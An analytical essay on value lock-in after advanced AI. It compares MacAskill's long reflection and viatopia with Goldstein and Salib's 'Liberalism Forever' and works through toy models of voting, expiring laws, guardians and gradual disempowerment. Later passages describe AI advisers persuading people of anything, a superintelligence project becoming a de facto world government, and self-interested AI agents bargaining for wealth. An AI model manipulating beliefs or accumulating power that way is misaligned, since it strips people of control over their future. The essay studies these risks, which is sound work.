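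None of these rules is neutral. A population cap, for example, overrides people whose religion tells them to have many children. An essay in Prospect recommends fixing only "meta-values", broad principles that help a society improve its morals without specifying what counts as improvement. But protecting meaningful choice requires deciding which choices are meaningful, as *Questions about value lock-in, paternalism, and empowerment* points out.

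A society can fix some things in order to leave others open, just as a carpenter fixes a door frame to the wall so that the door can swing. The harder problem is that the fixed things also limit how the rest can change, as the frame limits which way the door can go.

### How a fixed procedure steers what passes through it

Article V of the United States Constitution, which says how to amend the rest, has stayed the same since the eighteenth century. Americans have used it to abolish slavery, ban alcohol in 1919, and lift that ban in 1933. MacAskill takes the convention that wrote this constitution as a model. Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, summarizes the idea as locking in a way of deliberating that allows experiments, rather than a particular outcome.

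But Article V makes some parts of the Constitution harder to change than others. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the thirteen least populous, with less than 5% of the population, can block one. The article also barred any amendment ending the import of slaves before 1808, and it still bars any that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

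A toy model shows how much the threshold for changing a law can matter. Suppose a society switches between law A and law B, and in each generation the share of people who want to switch is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Moving from A to B takes a simple majority, but moving back may take a larger one.

| Majority needed to return to A | Chance of returning, per generation | Long-run share of time under B |
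|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 67% |
| 95% | 5% | 91% |

Both laws remain possible in every row, and public opinion favours neither, yet in the last row nine generations in ten live under B.

Even the order of voting can decide the result. Suppose three equal groups rank three plans as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If they vote between two plans and then between the winner and the remaining plan, the remaining plan always wins.

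A society can limit the hold of old rules by making them expire. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years, though that rule would have to be permanent or it too would expire. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

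Fast digital minds would complicate this, because people would have to choose how to measure time. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of calendar years. But for a mind running a million times faster than a human, 20 years of experience pass in about ten minutes, too quickly for any human to vote on renewing the law.

### The long reflection and viatopia

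Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then works out what a flourishing society would be before doing anything it can't undo. MacAskill thinks this would be worth spending many centuries on. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, says the motive is that later generations may disagree with us and will probably understand more than we do.

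Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, so he doesn't expect it to in future, though he grants that more of it probably wouldn't hurt. If he is right, a society could deliberate for centuries while its values changed for other reasons, such as growing wealth.

MacAskill's more recent proposal is less specific. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (Forethought, January 2026), he introduces "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards a wonderful outcome. He contrasts it with utopianism, which chooses an end state in advance, and with "protopianism", which solves one problem at a time. He warns that protopianism might lead people to take short-term gains at the expense of the long run.

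A viatopia would probably have material abundance, little risk of catastrophe, many options still open and better ways of making collective decisions. MacAskill also favours spreading power widely. He told Wiblin that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflection, partly because people with total power no longer face disagreement that might correct their views.

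### Markets and elections for ever

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), think writers on the long-run future underrate the institutions we already have. They would keep markets, and democratic governments to correct market failures, through the arrival of advanced AI and the settlement of space. Marx observed real pressures in early industrial society and predicted a crisis that only a new system could resolve. Goldstein and Salib reply that liberal societies instead produced the welfare state and jobs that nobody in Marx's time could have imagined.

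They see the way elections steer policy as a merit. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers can give each of them $1 million. A leader who needs 50 million votes can offer only $20 per voter, so spending the money on a vaccine worth more than $20 to each person would win more support. Voters can also remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy would be best. Being able to remove a bad ruler matters more if that ruler could live forever.

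Goldstein and Salib worry that a long reflection would be illiberal. At 3% growth, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted two calm centuries to prepare for such change would first have to stop that growth. They don't see what the proposal adds if the reflection is only the debate that free societies already have. People might instead ask a superintelligence to do the reflecting in an hour. They would then have to either obey its verdict, which is illiberal, or let it argue its case in public, where it might not convince them.

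The argument about growth is only partly right. A period of reflection has to prevent irreversible steps, but a lot of growth doesn't involve any. Sunlight brings Earth several thousand times as much energy as people now use, so the economy could in principle grow 370-fold without anyone claiming another star. However, the balance of power would probably shift many times during that growth, making the period much less calm than Ord and MacAskill want.

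An AI that outperforms humans at every task must also be better at persuasion, so the bigger danger is that a superintelligence could convince people of anything, not that it would fail to convince them. MacAskill expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI advisers, whose characters are now controlled by a few people at AI companies. Such advisers could settle what a free society believes without any formal power.

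Goldstein and Salib also offer a counterexample to viatopia, which MacAskill defines as a society with at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best outcome. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of reaching a society worth 50% of the best possible, or the country could stay democratic and be certain of reaching one worth 45%. Democracy has a much higher expected value, 45% against 10%, but only the coup could produce a viatopia. The example shows that maximising the chance of crossing the threshold would be foolish. But MacAskill's definition doesn't imply that anyone should do that, and he opposes concentrated power anyway.

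His essay also argues against relying on existing institutions. Without a positive vision, he says, society will default to whatever markets and geopolitics produce, and there is little reason to think the result will be anywhere near as good as it could be. Goldstein and Salib can accept this, because they say liberalism might achieve only 10% of the possible value and still be the best choice if nothing else would achieve more.

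### Would liberal institutions keep a society moving?

Goldstein and Salib rely on theorems showing that, under ideal conditions, a market reaches a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. By then people have made every worthwhile exchange, so they have no reason to change who owns what until tastes, technology or the law changes.

MacAskill fears that whoever first claims resources in space will keep them. Goldstein and Salib answer that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads and don't dominate world markets today. But new inventions helped erode such leads, and after technological maturity nobody could invent a substitute for a star. Goldstein and Salib also expect AI to make bargaining very easy, and say the main remaining question about allocation would then be who starts with what. That seems to support MacAskill's concern about how space is first divided.

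Before technological maturity, two civilisations that each want as many resources as possible can still gain by specialising. One might improve rockets while the other improves computers. Faster progress leaves more for both, because the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year.

Goldstein and Salib's democracy also needs some new permanent rules. If every AI system had a vote, a faction that began with one AI supporter and doubled every month would outnumber 100 million human voters in 27 months. They suggest remedies including a cap on the AI share of the vote, limits on copying, and a requirement to install basic liberal values in new AI systems. They would put many of these rules in a constitution, where ordinary majorities couldn't change them.

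This is MacAskill's lock-in paradox again. Installing liberal values in AI voters would preserve democracy by deciding in advance what those voters believe. Capping their share of the vote is less intrusive but still affects the result. If AI systems had 20% of the vote and all supported one party, that party could win with about 38% of the human vote.

Goldstein and Salib don't think value lock-in would weaken their case much, because markets can serve selfish people who never improve morally. A liberal society could therefore keep changing its products and governments while its values stayed the same. They accept that lock-in would be more worrying if a good life depends on things like art and friendship, not just on getting what one wants.

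The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Safety from catastrophe, and a delay on irreversible steps | Society's final aims | Unspecified, but it must be able to restrain every state |
| Viatopia | Low risk, shared power and good collective decisions | Final aims and most institutions | Unspecified, though MacAskill prefers several powers to one |
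| Liberalism forever | Markets, elections, rights and divided government | Products, owners, rulers and policies | Voters, courts and rival branches of government |

### What keeps rival values alive?

Leaving values open achieves little if everyone ends up with the same ones. The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks MacAskill's book neglects the institutions that prevent that convergence. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed before the culture became rigid. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that this era is also known as the Warring States period, and that rival values benefited from the absence of an empire.

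Schliesser doesn't conclude that variety requires war. Max Weber attributed variety to the division of labour, and Plato to the many passions that flourish in a democracy. But Schliesser thinks people who fear rigid values should study whatever prevents empires. He also complains that MacAskill mostly treats technology as the cause of lock-in. The same technology can have opposite effects. Writing, for example, let a few ideas influence society for thousands of years, but it also led to many new ones.

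That was a reasonable criticism of the book, but it applies less to MacAskill's later work, which discusses expiring laws, coalitions of democracies and safeguards against coups.

Schliesser's other criticism, from a later post, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), is harder to answer. He says that preserving a plurality of values isn't the same as accepting deep moral disagreement, which means tolerating closed-minded and cautious people too. He expects indignation and political resistance if reformers pursue ends that others find repugnant.

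Suppose a community of digital minds vows never to change its values. The community has settled, but it makes the wider society more varied. The society could force the community to stay open to persuasion, but that would remove one of the ways of life that openness was meant to protect. Leaving the community alone means accepting that part of the population has permanently fixed its own values, and perhaps its children's too.

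In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch offers a test of which fixed things are harmful. He calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice. Ideas survive in such a society by disabling people's ability to criticise them, whereas in a dynamic society they survive because people criticise them and still find them useful. By this test, a law protecting free speech could last for a million years without making a society static, as long as people remained free to criticise the law itself.

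The test would be harder to apply to designed minds. Someone could build citizens who love criticism and constantly argue about the constitution, but always end up supporting it. Their society would look dynamic, even though their designer had settled the result in advance. Whether a society seems to change also depends on the observer, and a mind running a million times faster than ours might reasonably call us static.

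Deutsch thinks static societies eventually fail because they can't solve new problems. He may be right, but dynamic societies have a short record. By his account, Athens and Florence each began to develop a dynamic culture and then lost it, and the only one that has lasted began with the Enlightenment, a few centuries ago.

### Who restrains the enforcer?

A body strong enough to protect a long reflection could also end it. Hanson's worry about a body that limits competition between values applies here too, and he says MacAskill doesn't consider the risk in his book. Hanson suspects many people want such limits because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition, though he doesn't accuse MacAskill of this.

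Whether a guardian is worth having depends on how its own risk compares with the risk it removes. Even a guardian that stops everyone else from locking in their values can make lock-in more likely, because it might impose its own. Suppose, for illustration, that without a guardian there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a single set of values takes over permanently. Over 500 years of reflection, the risk is about 5%. If a guardian removed this risk but had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of permanently imposing its own values, the total risk would rise to about 39%.

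MacAskill has since discussed a similar problem with Forethought's work on how an international project might build superintelligence. He told Wiblin that there is "a huge tension" between this idea and his opposition to concentrated power. He thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country because its members probably wouldn't all become authoritarian.

Suppose each of the five countries in a coalition has an independent 30% chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that all five do is 0.2%, and the chance that at least three do is 16%. A coalition that decides by majority is therefore about half as risky as one country. Requiring unanimity makes it much safer, but also lets any member block any change, including good ones. MacAskill also hopes the members would stop their AI from helping with a coup in any member country, which would lower the 30% risk.

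Goldstein and Salib doubt that a dominant power would arise from liberal democracies. No institution has ever dominated the world as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument requires, and elections and divided government exist partly to prevent this. They see no obvious reason why people who benefit from these protections would give them up.

But a dominant power might not need anyone's agreement. Forethought's essay describes how a project that built superintelligence could become something like a world government, because its AI would soon do more than 99% of the economy's work. A democracy could try to break up or take over the project, but that would be difficult if the project's AI already ran the army.

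### Change that people no longer direct

Since 2025, researchers have held a series of workshops on what could remain stable after AGI arrives. The first announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked which good equilibria are stable, "if any".

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a meeting held on 14 July 2025. There, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe, arguing that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive, for example when only two states compete. Both could be right, since a result for two states doesn't show what happens among many.

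Duvenaud, one of the organisers, said afterwards that nobody had proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. He wished the organisers had asked speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* gave a draft programme for the December meeting that included a talk by Millidge on when competition leads to recognisable values. Before the third workshop, in May 2026, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* still listed the question of whether any equilibrium preserves human values that don't help anyone compete.

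The four organisers named in Schaeffer's notes on the first workshop had all worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of society without a coup or a machine rebellion. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to keep it in the others.

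For example, a general strike can cripple a government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, but a government that gets only 1% that way can ignore the strike. Officials might still hold elections and listen to complaints, but they would have less reason to act on them.

A society in this condition might still change constantly. AI systems could found new industries, invent new arts and replace one government with another every year. An outside observer might be unable to predict any of this, in which case the society wouldn't count as locked in on the predictive definition. But the people living there would have no influence over these changes, so continued change doesn't guarantee an open future, at least for humans.

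Goldstein and Salib think this account underestimates democracy. Voters don't want to starve, so they would tax the AI economy and share out the proceeds. People would then remain the main customers, and firms would keep making what people want. Goldstein and Salib also think the comparison with oil states, whose rulers can ignore their citizens, is wrong. An oil state owns the oil and needs only a few workers to sell it abroad, whereas a state that taxed privately owned AI would still need the owners to cooperate. They add that wages might not collapse, because hiring people can be profitable even when AI is better at every job, if the AI has more valuable things to do.

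These points show that disempowerment isn't inevitable, but they are strongest if AI has many owners and the government still has to obey election results. If a few people own most of the AI, the state needs the cooperation of only those few. Goldstein and Salib reply that a majority could vote to take the wealth away, but this assumes the police and army would enforce the vote.

They also consider whether rulers would still fear a revolt, one reason elites have shared power in the past. They suggest AI agents with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth. That could restrain a ruler, but the agents would be bargaining for themselves and might have no interest in representing humans.

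Redistribution would also have to last. Suppose taxes give people control of 20% of all spending, but countries compete for AI companies by cutting that share by a hundredth of its value every year. People would control about 7% after a century and 0.1% after five centuries, even though the largest cut would be from 20% to 19.8%.
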